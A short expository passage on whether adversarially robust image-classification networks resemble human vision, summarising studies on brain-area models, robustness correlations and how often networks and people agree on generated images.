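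*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used brain scans to build network models of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Small targeted perturbations changed the predicted responses in brain-like ways in robust models but not in standard ones. The effect of such perturbations on real brain responses is unknown, according to the study. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak average correlation between robustness and measures of similarity to human vision, though some measures predicted robustness well.

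Robust networks still differ from people on images other than ordinary photographs. Salvatore and colleagues found that the main directions of variation in the most robust networks' class regions overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than by chance. Reznik and colleagues compared 17 robust networks with people on generated pictures and found that the more robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often. Pairs of these networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as a network agreed with a person. Adversarial training therefore seems to make networks sensitive to some of the same changes as people without giving them a common way of dividing images into classes.
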